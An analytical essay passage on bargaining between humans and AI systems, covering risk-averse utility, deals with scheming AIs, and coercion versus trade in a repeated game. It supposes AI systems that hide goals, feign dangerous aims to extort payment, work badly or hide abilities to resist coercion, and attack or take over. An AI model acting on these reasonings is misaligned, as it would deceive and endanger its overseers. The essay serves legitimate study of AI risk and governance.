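Changing what AI systems want could also make peace more likely. If designers could make a system risk-averse about resources, a small share of them might keep it from starting a war. The table shows the smallest share of 100 units that would keep an AI at peace if it would get all 100 by winning a war and none by losing. The risk-averse AI has the bounded utility x/(x + 1) for x units, so the first unit is worth more to it than all the rest.

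| Chance that the AI would win | Payment if its utility is linear | Payment if it is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 |
| 90% | 90 | 8 |
| 99% | 99 | 50 |

If an AI is risk-averse, a small offer can be enough to keep the peace when the outcome of a war is uncertain, but a much larger one is needed when the AI is almost sure to win. Risk aversion would also deter the crime in the reader's example. An AI with this utility function and 100 units of wealth would not risk them to double its wealth if the chance of being caught were more than about 0.5 per cent.

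Designers may not be able to produce such preferences reliably. As Goldstein explains, AI systems learn their goals indirectly through training, and a goal that seems right during training may lead to different behaviour in new situations. A system might be cautious in tests with small sums but reckless when it could seize a great deal. Even if most systems were cautious, that would offer little protection against one that was not.

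Humans can trade with AI systems without changing the systems' preferences. *Making Deals with Early Schemers*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is about bargaining with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply-Satisfied AI Preferences*, a 2026 post, is about giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources. The weakest systems should accept the smallest offers. If an AI has a 2 per cent chance of seizing 100 units, even one with linear utility should prefer a guaranteed 3 units. In return, it might reveal its goals or report other systems that were hiding theirs.

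The AI would have to trust humans to pay. At present an owner can legally break a promise to an AI system, take back what the system has received or delete it before it is paid. If it doubts that it will be paid, even a cautious AI may attack. Suppose the risk-averse AI has been promised 10 units and would win a war nine times in ten. It prefers war if it sees more than a 2 per cent chance that it will not get the 10 units. A trustee or a court could hold the payment, but the AI would also need to believe that the owner could not override the trustee or court.

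An AI that wants money could also pretend to have dangerous goals so that humans would pay it to give them up. Paying for useful work avoids this problem, because the payments stop when the work does. Paying an AI not to cause harm invites further threats, as the reader warned in his reply to Barnett.

### Who would coerce whom

As long as companies own AI systems, humans are coercing any system whose own goals conflict with its work. Goldstein thinks systematically enslaving AI systems within existing states could give them a strong incentive to start a civil war.

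In Salib and Goldstein's repeated game, the players can trade, cheat or attack, but they can't coerce each other. Suppose that humans can also force an AI to work, taking 5 a round and leaving it 1, and that the AI can only submit or attack, with an attack worth 5,000 to it. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9996, submitting is worth 2,500 to the AI, so it attacks. Humans who foresee this will trade instead, which is worth 7,500 to each side. At δ = 0.9999, submitting is worth 10,000, so the AI submits, and humans get 50,000 from coercion, compared with 30,000 from trade.

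The patience that makes trade stable can therefore also make coercion stable, as we would expect from the folk theorem. In practice, an AI could make coercion less profitable by working badly or hiding its abilities, as slaves did, unless its owner could retrain it to work willingly.

If AI systems became the stronger side, they too would have to choose between paying people to work and forcing them. Salib and Goldstein hope that human work will remain valuable to AI systems. That would give the systems a reason to keep people alive, but not necessarily to pay them. The landowner in the earlier example used force once guarding workers was cheap enough, and an AI that could watch everyone all the time might guard them for less than any landowner could. If human work were worth little, the AI would have no reason to force people to do it, but it might still want the land and energy they live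 on.
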